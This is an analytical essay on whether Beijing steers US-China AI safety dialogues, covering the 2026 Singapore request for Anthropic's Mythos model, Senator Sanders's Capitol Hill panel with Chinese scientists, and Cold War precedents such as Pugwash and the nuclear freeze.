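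Trump's response seriously weakens the claim that AI safety talk is an instrument of American state policy. A government using such talk against China would not usually call it a "hoax". Trump wants to keep the lead and keeps many of the chip controls, but he does not need safety arguments for either.

Not all safety advocates want an American lead. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group that advised Senator Bernie Sanders on a bill to ban superintelligence, wants the two countries to monitor each other so that neither builds AI that improves itself. That proposal would restrict American companies most, since they are closest to building such AI. The IDAIS scientists also asked both countries to accept checks, and none of their statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London supports chip restrictions. The claim that safety advocates also favour chip controls is true of Anthropic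 and some people in Washington, but it poorly describes the people who run the dialogues.

The earlier objection that a mutual cap protects whoever is ahead still stands. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in ChinaTalk, applies it to Plan A, a proposal for the two countries to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks Beijing may see the plan as a covert way to contain China, and notes that China appears to be racing towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal, but such a threat is unlikely to reassure anyone who already suspects containment.

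### Talks as a source of intelligence

Chinese fears that joint testing would serve American intelligence agencies have a technical basis. According to the Geopolitechs writer, thoroughly testing an advanced model requires access to its training data, weights and code, and some Chinese experts worry that government data and company secrets could leak. They would probably refuse to give foreigners this access, but if testers could only query a model from outside, neither country could be sure that the other was keeping its promises.

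A former American official has given Chinese proponents of this claim some grounds for suspicion. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the planned official talks at an Asia Society event in July 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her saying that the talks give Washington "visibility" into China's plans, successes and failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

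Chu was speaking about conversations between officials, not joint testing or Track II, and had left that embassy post long before. She was also trying to persuade sceptical Americans that talks are worth having, so it was natural to argue that they benefit US security. Still, a Chinese security officer who read her remarks would find them a good reason to limit what Chinese scientists say abroad. If a Chinese official had said the same about talks with Americans, some people in Washington would quote it as proof of bad faith.

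Washington also uses dialogue for other purposes. Beran recalled that the Biden administration floated ideas through Track II, and in late 2024 the United States gathered other countries' AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. Kimmel recommends that governments tell unofficial experts which gaps in their knowledge need filling and move closer to the margins of the Track II dialogues. That would be useful, and open requests for expertise are not steering, but Chinese participants would be more likely to wonder on whose behalf an American professor was asking questions.

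To get around the testing problem, American experts in Track II have suggested that the two sides compare testing methods, standards and ways of reducing risk without sharing their models. This would give intelligence agencies much less to collect, but it would also verify very little.

Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety, to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found his respondents through professional connections and referrals, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Still, the gap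 between the groups is what one would expect if experts can agree on a topic more easily than governments can act on it.

The strongest topics across both ratings included chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI models and the risks from non-state actors. The containment argument is weaker on those subjects, because a terrorist attack would hurt both countries and neither gains by leaving the other exposed. Kimmel warns that each government might want talks that achieve nothing, because talking makes it look responsible while delaying binding rules.

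### What Beijing's reaction says about steering

In September, the head of a leading American AI company called for a slowdown, and two of his rivals agreed. Chinese state media attacked him, and on 23 September China Daily was still arguing against slowing down in *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026). This is evidence against the suspicion that Beijing uses safety dialogues to slow American AI, because a government with that aim should have welcomed his call.

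The episode also shows that the Chinese scientists differed from the official line. In April, the Chinese signatories of the London statement asked governments and developers to delay some releases, a position closer to Amodei's than to the one Chinese newspapers took five months later.

Although the essay also demanded chip restrictions, Beijing could have praised the slowdown and rejected the restrictions, or pressed the three companies to keep their promises. China Daily did neither, though it supported cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone.

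Another reply is that Beijing might denounce a slowdown in print and encourage it at a dialogue, because state media write for the Chinese public and foreign readers, while a delegate speaks privately to scientists. Open approval might even have hurt the idea in Washington, where Trump was already presenting it as a gift to China. This is possible, but it needs evidence of the private encouragement. If public hostility counts as that evidence, Beijing's reaction can never count against the theory. The reply also doesn't explain why the attacks were so forceful, since silence would have protected the idea just as well.

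A better reply is that Beijing has other aims. Chinese diplomats argue that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances, while China concentrates on applying AI across its economy. Officials with that message would welcome warnings about accidents in American laboratories and resist any suggestion that Chinese progress is dangerous. They might also want recognition, a larger role for the UN or relief from export controls, none of which requires a slowdown. The September record counts against the theory that Beijing wants to slow its rival through safety talk, but it is compatible with Beijing steering the dialogues for these other purposes.

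Beijing's interests could also change. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that China appeared more willing to discuss an agreement as it fell behind, and that it was closely watching incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that Beijing would want a negotiated solution while at a disadvantage. If Chan is right and the gap widens, a mutual slowdown will look better to Beijing than it did in September. It would then be hard to tell from a Chinese endorsement alone whether officials feared the technology or wanted time to catch up.

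## The Singapore request and the Capitol Hill panel of April 2026

In April 2026, two events led Americans to suspect that Beijing was speaking through Chinese experts. At a private meeting in Singapore, a think-tank representative asked Anthropic for its most powerful model. In Washington, two Chinese professors appeared by video at a senator's public event on the dangers of AI.

### The request in Singapore

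At a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment, a woman from a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic officials outside the sessions and pressed the company to change its position and give Beijing access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic refused. Many of the sessions dealt with domestic regulation of AI, and the meeting's rules barred participants from attributing what others said. The New York Times reported the request on 12 May, the day before Trump was due in Beijing, and La Nación published a Spanish version of the report, *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*.

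The company had given only the US government and more than 40 companies and other organisations access to the model, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

The Times said the request was not an official government demand, but that such exchanges often prepare the way for formal diplomacy. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. Some in the Trump administration saw it as another sign that Beijing would try every possible way to get access to the model. US officials said the Chinese government had almost certainly approved and directed the message.

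Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said he was not familiar with the exchange and that China wanted to balance AI development with safety. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher who organised the meeting, would not discuss what anyone had said there. He defended such meetings in general, saying experts from the two countries had to keep talking about the risks of AI. Anthropic declined to comment on the request.

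The story therefore relies on unnamed people who were briefed on the conversations. Nobody involved has publicly confirmed or denied it. The Times names neither the woman nor her think tank, so readers can't tell whether she works somewhere like CICIR, which analysts link to the Ministry of State Security, or at a university centre.

### Approved or directed

The US officials claimed that Beijing had approved and directed the message. The Times account includes no evidence for either claim. Most Chinese academics need permission to travel to such meetings, so someone may well have cleared the woman's trip, but that would not show that anyone approved what she said there. The officials may have had intelligence they could not discuss, or they may have assumed that nobody from a Chinese think tank would make such a request on their own initiative.

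Each of the four imagined participants from the opening section could have made it, and different evidence would point to each.

| Who she might resemble | What would support this |
|---|---|
| The scientist from Chengdu, who speaks for herself | Earlier articles or talks in which she argued for shared access to such models; no contact with officials about the request |
| The law professor, who leaves things out | Remarks to colleagues at home that China should offer something in return, such as limits on its own open models |
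| The ambassador, who carries a message openly | Instructions from a ministry; Anthropic staff who recall her making clear that officials wanted an answer |
| The consultant, who hides a sponsor | An undisclosed post in, or payment from, a state agency that planned the approach |

The ambassador is probably the closest match. According to the Times, Chinese officials were making the same argument, and the woman reportedly wanted access for Beijing rather than for her own institute. Months later, officials in Beijing were still asking why Anthropic denied China access to its systems for normal purposes, according to people quoted in *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times in August. But Chinese analysts outside government were also worried about Mythos, and one of them could have raised the subject with Anthropic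 staff over coffee without asking a ministry first.

Her exact words would be the best evidence of whether she was carrying a message from Beijing. Any security specialist might ask "Would you consider giving Chinese researchers access?", but "Beijing would like to know on what terms you would grant access" would be a message from the government. The reporter may have written "Beijing" as shorthand for either. Anthropic's staff know what she said and Carnegie knows who she is, so the two organisations could settle much of this without any secret intelligence. Both have reasons to stay quiet. Carnegie, for example, would find it hard to invite Chinese experts again if it identified one.

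Even if a ministry sent her, she was not necessarily steering the dialogue. She raised the matter with a company, about a product, outside the sessions, and nothing in the Times account suggests that she tried to change what the group discussed or published. In that case, she would have been using Carnegie's meeting to reach people whom Chinese officials could not easily meet elsewhere, because Anthropic does not operate in China and in 2025 had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services.

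That is still a problem for a host, because American companies might stop sending staff to meetings where someone may press them for their technology, and security officials might start treating all such meetings as efforts to collect intelligence. However, the alarm in Washington seems somewhat out of proportion to the approach, since a person who asks a company for access and accepts a refusal has shown what Beijing may want but has not tried to steal it.

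### The case for access

The Chinese argument was that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to restrict access to their newest models so tightly, because China needed them to find flaws in its own software and protect its critical infrastructure. Many of the same programs run in both countries, so a Chinese hospital or power company has the same interest in repairing them as an American one. Early access had given about 40 organisations a head start.

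The best support for this argument is in the Times report, in which former US officials said that American officials hoped to keep delaying China's access to the best chips so that US intelligence agencies could use the new model to get into sensitive Chinese networks. A Chinese security specialist who read that would reasonably want the same tool for defence.

A model that finds flaws for its owner to repair also finds flaws in other people's systems. Anthropic could not have checked how a Chinese agency used Mythos, just as China cannot check how American agencies use it. Sharing the flaws Mythos finds, instead of the model itself, would give China much of the defensive benefit with less risk. The former US officials Kimmel surveyed were hopeful about talks on a similar idea, using new models to repair open-source software.

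By June, the US government also had a say in whether Anthropic could grant a request like the one made in Singapore. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to obtain licences before giving its later Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign entities anywhere. Anthropic temporarily disabled both models, then reached a resolution with the administration.

### The panel in Washington

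Senator Bernie Sanders held his event at the Capitol on the evening of 29 April. It lasted about 75 minutes and was publicly livestreamed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal appeared with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who joined by video at seven in the morning Beijing time, so Chinese accounts date the event to 30 April.

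Sanders introduced Xue as the chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng as a member, so the audience knew their official roles. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a full transcript. For the Chinese speakers' opening answers, the transcript closely matches the machine captions in FindTube's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*.

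Zeng spoke mostly about the technology. He had signed a statement against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and said that nobody had scientific evidence of a way to keep it safe. He doubted that anyone could ever prove an AI system completely safe, citing Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's results on the limits of mathematical proof. He disagreed with Krueger, who expected superintelligence to push humans aside. Zeng argued that people might instead teach it to be "super altruistic" by treating other species better themselves, an argument that a ministry seems unlikely to have drafted.

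Xue's remarks were closer to policy. He called existing international efforts, including those of the UN, "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He described China's rules as a balance between innovation and safety that "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". Near the end, he asked to add to Zeng's answer. He said that the "AI race" between the United States and China was an inaccurate narrative, that the two countries should find "safe zones" for cooperation such as AI safety, and that they should help poorer countries so that a few countries and companies did not hold all the powerful tools.

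Two of these points are close to official positions. The Global AI Governance Initiative also calls for help for developing countries, and Beijing would be glad if Americans stopped talking about a race. But neither speaker mentioned chips, export controls or the Initiative. If either had orders to promote Beijing's main demands, they missed a rare chance to present them to an audience in Congress.

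Xue and Zeng also left out important subjects. Xue said that Chinese internet rules protected children and "social safety" and aimed to make information accurate and true, but he did not mention that the same rules suppress political speech. Zeng returned to Sanders's earlier question about children to praise a new Chinese rule on chatbots that imitate people. Neither discussed surveillance or the Chinese military's use of AI, and Sanders did not ask about them. On these subjects, Xue in particular resembles the law professor.

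### How Tsinghua reported it

Xue's institute at Tsinghua published two accounts, and comparing them with the transcript shows how a readout can drift towards official language. Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), dated 6 May, reports that the participants agreed that AI governance "should be treated as a global public good". It also adds "mutual recognition of standards" and "shared risk monitoring systems" to Xue's proposals for the safe zones. The transcript contains neither the agreement nor the two added proposals.

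A week later the institute posted *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), which it called a transcript of Xue's exchanges with Sanders. The added proposals do not appear there either, which undermines the institute's first account. In this version, Sanders also quotes an earlier lecture in which Xue called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room" and asks him how countries could cooperate. But at the event, Sanders asked the panel what history could teach about existential crises, and Xue volunteered his answer after Zeng's.

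Most likely, Sanders's office had sent questions beforehand and the institute published Xue's prepared answers. If so, he came to the panel with those three points ready and made sure to deliver them. Most panellists do the same, so this is not evidence of whether an official had seen the notes.

The 6 May account is a small case of co-optation at most. Tegmark and Krueger did not call AI governance a global public good in the discussion, which was public and can be checked. A Chinese reader of the account could think that two Western scientists had endorsed a phrase that Chinese diplomats like. The wording could also have come from a press officer who had the Venice statement in mind.

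### Critics and defenders

Much of the criticism came before the panelists spoke. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Representative Pat Harrigan told his followers that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table", just after Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was milder, telling Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them.

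Others went further. In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, published in The Daily Wire, Stoll wrote that Sanders was working with people closely linked to the Communist Party. Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat* reported that Rick Crawford, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, had called Sanders a threat to national security. It also noted that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach.

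These critics were right that the speakers had official connections, which Sanders announced. They offered no evidence that Beijing had arranged the event or told the speakers what to say. The panel had no power to set American rules, and neither professor asked the United States to slow down while China carried on.

Pekingnology quotes a Washington Post editorial, published after the event, which said that the two Chinese academics had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". That overstates what they said in the transcript. Xue listed the UN's scientific panel and planned dialogue among the efforts that were not working well enough, and Zeng mentioned that he had briefed the Security Council. Neither argued for Beijing's position that the UN should be the main channel.

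Sanders told his critics that he could not understand how anyone could ignore leading scientists' warnings that AI might escape human control, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that tries to interest conservatives in AI safety, accepted that Washington should talk to China about AI, but "from a position of strength". An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, praised Sanders for seeking common standards and progress towards a treaty.

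Bessent's position soon shifted. Semafor reported that in May, after Trump's trip to Beijing, he said the two governments would discuss best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. He could reasonably argue that officials negotiating for their country differ from foreign professors addressing Congress, but he was describing the kind of safe zone that Xue had proposed. Some senators also distrusted the official channel, including Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who thought it would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

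### A private request and a public event

If a ministry wanted something specific from an American company, a private conversation in Singapore was a much better place to ask than a Senate livestream. Because the conversation was private, outsiders have only one newspaper report, without names or exact words, and a confident guess from US officials. The Capitol Hill panel was recorded, so a reader can compare the Post's description with what Xue said, or Tsinghua's readout with the recording, in an hour.

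At a public event, a Chinese professor who knows that officials at home may watch has every reason to avoid sensitive topics, so if he says nothing awkward about Chinese surveillance, that shows little about what he thinks. He may also raise official demands only in private. The recording shows that the panel was not used to promote Beijing's campaign against export controls, but it can't show what the same people say elsewhere.

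### Data centres and the charge of serving Beijing

Sanders's opponents already objected to a bill he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed in March, which would ban new AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules. His office said the bill would slow the development of AI. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called the proposal "idiocy" that would help China. Xue and Zeng can't have inspired the bill at the panel, which took place a month later. But the bill made it easy to treat warnings about AI, local protests and Chinese influence as a single story.

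In June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed there was "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were partly fuelling opposition to data centres, according to Scott (2026) in *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*. Trump at first dismissed the concern, answering "No, I'm not worried about it" when asked that week whether he was concerned that China was funding the movement (Prokerala, *Trump dismisses concerns on China backing opposition to data centre projects*).

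By 31 August Trump was saying that China "could not be happier" with the movement, though he did not repeat the allegation that Beijing was stirring it up, according to The Straits Times' *China ‘could not be happier’* (2026). On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* prints the posts in full, including his accusation that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". The Los Angeles Times reported that month that Trump had accused China of fuelling the opposition, but quoted only the line about China being happy. In the posts themselves, he claimed that China benefits from the opposition.

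Members of his administration and their allies did claim that China was behind it. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that foreign propaganda was flooding the places where companies planned to build. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a large data centre in Utah, spoke of Chinese accounts and a resistance fund of hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither man offered concrete evidence. O'Leary's own team could point to only tens of thousands of dollars in possibly foreign money, according to The Insider, a Russian-language outlet relaying the Washington Post.

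The best evidence came from OpenAI, which in June banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that had produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. X found similar images in late August when it looked into suspected Chinese operations. So someone in China probably did try to influence the debate covertly. But *Upset About Data Centers?*, a Wall Street Journal column reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that Albert Zhang, who works on OpenAI's misuse team, said some of the posts had "like three views". OpenAI's modest account of the operation is more credible because the company needs data centres and would gain if voters believed that China was behind the protests.

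Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main reports and found three kinds of evidence: small bot networks with little reach, critical coverage in Chinese state media, and a billionaire aligned with the Party who funds fringe American groups. He thinks some of those groups, along with many angry residents, helped to block data centres in one or two places. Masley often defends data centres against complaints about their water use, so he has no obvious reason to protect their opponents.

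The scale of the opposition also makes a foreign cause unlikely. In polls Masley cites, registered voters were evenly split on a nearby data centre in August 2025, and by May 2026 opposition had reached 71 percent. A Fox News survey in July found 60 percent of Republicans opposed to one in their area. Vice President J.D. Vance said nearly all the backlash came from places where a data centre meant higher electricity bills. Residents fighting projects in Oklahoma and Tennessee told reporters they paid for their lawsuits with small donations collected at barbecues and on doorsteps. Ryan Fedasiuk, who had studied Chinese talent contests and now works at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that Party propaganda against data centres was a real problem. But he said that telling hundreds of millions of opponents that the Party had paid for their opinions was a losing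 message.

None of this evidence concerns safety dialogues. The covert accounts posted about electricity prices, and nobody has tied them to Sanders's panel, IDAIS or Carnegie. Semafor's *China has a growing role in US tech discourse* reports that a Republican lawmaker wanted legal action against nonprofits he said China was backing, so the organisations that host such meetings could eventually face the same accusation.

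Trump's posts have a serious argument behind them. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, China would gain, whatever the motives of those who asked for the slowdown. The argument applies to Sanders's moratorium, which would bind only the United States. It applies much less to Amodei, who wants to keep the best chips out of China and describes the Communist Party as "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments.

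## Soviet use of Pugwash and the peace movement

During the Cold War, Americans accused people who warned about nuclear weapons of serving the Soviet Union. Historians can test these accusations better than anyone can yet test similar ones about AI, because parts of the Soviet archives opened in the 1990s. Moscow reached foreigners who feared nuclear war through at least two channels. It largely controlled the World Peace Council but had much less control over the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides met in private.

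### The World Peace Council

The World Peace Council grew out of a congress of intellectuals in the Polish city of Wrocław in August 1948. The guests included Pablo Picasso and Bertolt Brecht, and the head of the Soviet Writers' Union led the Soviet delegation. In March 1950 a committee from this movement met in Stockholm and issued the Stockholm Appeal, which called for an absolute ban on atomic weapons and said that any government that used them first should be treated as a war criminal. The organisers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures, many of them from communist countries, where refusing to sign could be dangerous. The committee became the World Peace Council later that year.

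The appeal suited Moscow because a ban on atomic weapons alone would have removed the American advantage without affecting the Soviet Union's much larger armies in Europe. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only in August 1949 and was still far behind the United States. Many Western signatories probably thought only about the bomb.

In Kraft and Sachse's edited volume *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), Geoffrey Roberts describes how a Soviet proposal to the Council in February 1951 led to an economic conference in Moscow the next year. The Soviet government's political aim was to weaken the Western trade blockade of the communist bloc. The peace movement used its contacts to find guests, and 470 delegates from 48 countries attended.

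American officials later classified such work as active measures, the Soviet term for covert and semi-covert operations to influence foreign opinion and policy. *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), a US interagency report, defined propaganda as information that reflects a government's point of view and active measures as deceptive operations, such as the use of front groups. The World Peace Council was an active measure because it presented itself as an independent movement, whereas a *Pravda* editorial was propaganda because readers knew who published it.

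Active measures could also target joint statements. In 1986 American and Soviet passengers on a "peace cruise" issued an appeal. The organisers said the passengers had drafted it on board, but according to US officials, several people, including a retired Soviet general, had written it in Moscow months earlier. Few American organisations supported it that year.

### The founding of Pugwash

In July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto warning that nuclear war could end human life. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. Russell wanted scientists from both blocs to meet, and twenty-two scientists from ten countries did so in July 1957 at the estate of Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Eaton, an industrialist, paid for the meeting.

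The two channels shared one important figure, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Nobel laureate and Communist who signed the manifesto and helped Russell plan the conference while president of the World Peace Council. His involvement was a real link to Moscow, but it reveals little about how the conferences worked. Russell had criticised Soviet communism for decades, and neither of the main organisers took orders from Moscow. Joseph Rotblat was a Polish-born physicist in Britain, and Eugene Rabinowitch was a Russian-born biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the United States.

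In April 1955, before the first Pugwash meeting, Russell sent a draft of the manifesto to the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn. With the Party leadership's approval, Skobeltsyn replied fairly warmly but asked for a meeting to edit the final text. Russell published it without meeting him, and no Soviet scientist signed.

### How Moscow steered its delegation

According to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov's *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, Soviet scientists began attending a few conferences abroad in the mid-1950s, and their travel soon became official and strategic. Fabian Lüscher, another contributor to the Kraft and Sachse volume, traced this change at Pugwash through the files of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

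The Party's top leadership chose the delegates. For the first conference it approved the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin, Skobeltsyn, and the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the group. Topchiev was a vice-president of the Academy and had been a Party member since 1932. The fourth member, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as Topchiev's interpreter and aide, and also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

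Some scientists, such as Andrei Sakharov, had no chance of attending Pugwash meetings. Sakharov, who had helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, treats the letters as a critique of Soviet science diplomacy and of the limits of Pugwash itself. By 1982 the authorities had banished him to the closed city of Gorky. He wrote his second letter for an anniversary meeting in Canada, but it never reached the meeting and arrived in the West months later.

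For the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in spring 1958, the Academy also gave delegates twelve pages of instructions. The delegates were to mobilise scientists for a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to tests, and to connect the launch of the Sputnik satellite with the choice between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. They were also to maintain that only the military uses of nuclear energy endangered health. Half a year earlier, a tank of radioactive waste had exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. Moscow had kept the explosion secret, and it is unclear whether any of the delegates knew about it.

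Later instructions changed with current events. For the September 1958 conference in Kitzbühel, Austria, the Academy wanted its scientists to persuade the participants to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East. For the next conference, in 1959, it told them to insist on a permanent end to all nuclear tests and to reject Western doubts about whether inspectors could detect underground explosions. Rotblat remembered the discussions there as very heated.

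Soviet delegates looked for public declarations they could take home. Topchiev opened the Kitzbühel meeting by reading a telegram from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and some Western scientists took this as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated their government's position. The conference ended with the Vienna Declaration on the dangers of the nuclear age, and the organisers had it read out to an audience of 10,000. Topchiev told the Academy that the Soviet view had prevailed in the drafting, but he was probably exaggerating, because the declaration had developed from a list of common beliefs that Rabinowitch wrote.

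In August 1957, a month after the first Pugwash conference, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Party leadership that scientists' opposition to nuclear tests carried great weight with the public. The leadership ordered a press campaign and a large conference. By 13 August officials had collected signatures from 198 scientists for a statement that praised Pugwash and supported Moscow's latest proposal, a halt to testing without inspections. More than 2,000 scientists and scholars met in Moscow on 6 September.

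Soviet readers got a selective picture of the Pugwash conferences. In October 1959 Topchiev sent the Party leadership a paper by Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist who attended the conferences and wanted to make deterrence more stable. Topchiev advised against publishing it, because any newspaper that printed it would have to criticise it sharply, which would offend Szilard, a useful contact. When the conference met in Moscow in late 1960, the official statement described a cordial atmosphere, while the Soviet delegation's internal report described constant arguments with the Americans.

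The instructions and the push for declarations were plainly forms of steering. Topchiev resembled the retired ambassador among the four imagined participants, because everyone at the meetings could guess whom he spoke for. Pavlichenko was closer to the consultant with a hidden sponsor.

The documents don't show how faithfully the scientists followed their orders. Lüscher points out that the scientists also used their reports to argue for being allowed to go again, so they had good reason to describe every discussion as a victory for the Party line. Very little evidence survives of what they said over meals. Topchiev also brought ideas from the West to the Soviet leadership. In June 1958 he and the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme passed Khrushchev a proposal from Szilard for unofficial talks between small groups of Soviet and American scientists. The leadership approved, and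 the talks began in Moscow after the 1960 conference.

### How the Western organisers responded

Russell set out his conditions in October 1956, when Topchiev visited him in the Welsh village of Chirk. The participants would meet as scientists, adopt only unanimous resolutions and leave out disputed political questions. Unanimity gave every participant a veto, so any Western scientist could block Soviet wording and the Soviet delegates could block criticism of Moscow.

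From 1960 the Pugwash leaders described their policy as "private, but not secret". They wanted participants to talk freely and governments to listen, which became harder when newspapers reported the meetings as propaganda contests. Much of the useful work took place in small working groups that discussed prepared papers. In 1967 Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell University, advised the American organisers to confine polemics to a plenary session and to speak very frankly to the Soviet participants about the problem. It is unclear whether they followed his advice.

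Alvin Weinberg, an American physicist, recalled a Pugwash conference at which the Soviet scientists argued their case "relentlessly and skillfully" and held out for their own phrasing. In 1967 a State Department official complained that a statement by the organising committee was one-sided. He understood that the Americans had accepted it as "bacon" for the Soviet scientists to take home, but thought that such statements damaged the conferences' reputation.

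It was often hard to separate Soviet pressure from sincere agreement. At a 1964 conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a NATO nuclear force with multinational crews. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, called the conference a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Bentley Glass, an American biologist who helped to run Pugwash, denied that the Russians had twisted American opinion, and said officials were overestimating how much support the plan had at home. Washington soon dropped the plan, which suggests he was right about the lack of support.

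The Western organisers' worst publicity problem was their own sponsor, Cyrus Eaton. He admired Khrushchev, and in 1960 he won the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize. That September he told a news agency that "his" conference was going to Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* describes this as the last straw. Zaidi, in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, defends Eaton as genuinely committed to peace. Even if he was, he made it easier for critics to describe the scientists as Moscow's friends.

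In the early 1960s the American group stopped taking Eaton's money, which made it independent of him but left it short of funds. It approached about thirty foundations in 1963, and at least half refused. That June, one of its leaders wrote that the group had "practically no funds at hand".

### The Senate investigation

*Pugwash Conferences* (1961), a staff study by the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Internal Security Subcommittee, argued that Soviet scientists came to the meetings as captives of an inflexible dogma and that Western scientists could not compete with them. The subcommittee's chairman, Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, called the meetings "communist conclaves". According to Paul Rubinson's chapter on the American group in the Kraft and Sachse volume, the study's evidence came from friendly coverage of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as *The Daily Worker*.

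That March, the subcommittee had also accused the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Linus Pauling of consistent bias towards Moscow (The Press, *Pro-Soviet Bias*, 1961). It claimed that communists had exploited his petition against nuclear tests.

Dodd's staff were right that the Soviet delegates served their government, although they had none of the documents that later proved it. Their claim about the Americans was much weaker. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went to the 1958 conference and afterward told President Eisenhower's advisers that a test ban would not endanger American security. He also went to the 1960 conference, then reported to the State Department on Soviet willingness to negotiate. He later became President Kennedy's science adviser, and in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear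 tests except those underground.

During the Senate hearings on that treaty, conservatives said that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in 1960 while Moscow was planning new tests. The Soviet Union did resume testing in September 1961, but the scientists may not have known of any such plan, or Khrushchev may have changed his mind during the Berlin crisis that summer. Either way, a friendly conversation with a Soviet physicist was poor evidence of what the Soviet military would do next.

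The accusations did more damage later. Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd ever accused him of being soft on communism. In 1964 the White House refused to send the customary greeting to the Karlovy Vary conference. The subcommittee also updated its case in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964). Rubinson thinks the American group lost access to officials partly because it took the charge of communist sympathies too lightly, but Johnson was also falling out with scientists over the Vietnam War.

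### The KGB and the nuclear freeze

A similar argument began in the early 1980s over the nuclear freeze, an American campaign for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *The SDI*, a history of the American anti-nuclear movement under President Reagan, traces the idea to Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst who presented it to a pacifist organisation in 1979. By spring 1982 the movement was strong enough that the White House set up a group to counter its influence.

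Moscow had an interest in the freeze campaign because a freeze would have blocked NATO's plan to put new medium-range missiles in Western Europe. According to the State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983), that plan was the main target of such measures.

Some writers concluded that the KGB was behind much of the movement. In *The KGB's Magical War for "Peace"*, Barron wrote in *Reader's Digest* that most freeze supporters were patriotic and sensible, but that people working for "communist tyranny" had penetrated and manipulated their movement to an "amazing degree". *The KGB and the Nuclear Freeze*, a press article from the same period, cited a source who said that the FBI had "hard intelligence" on Soviet efforts to exploit the movement.

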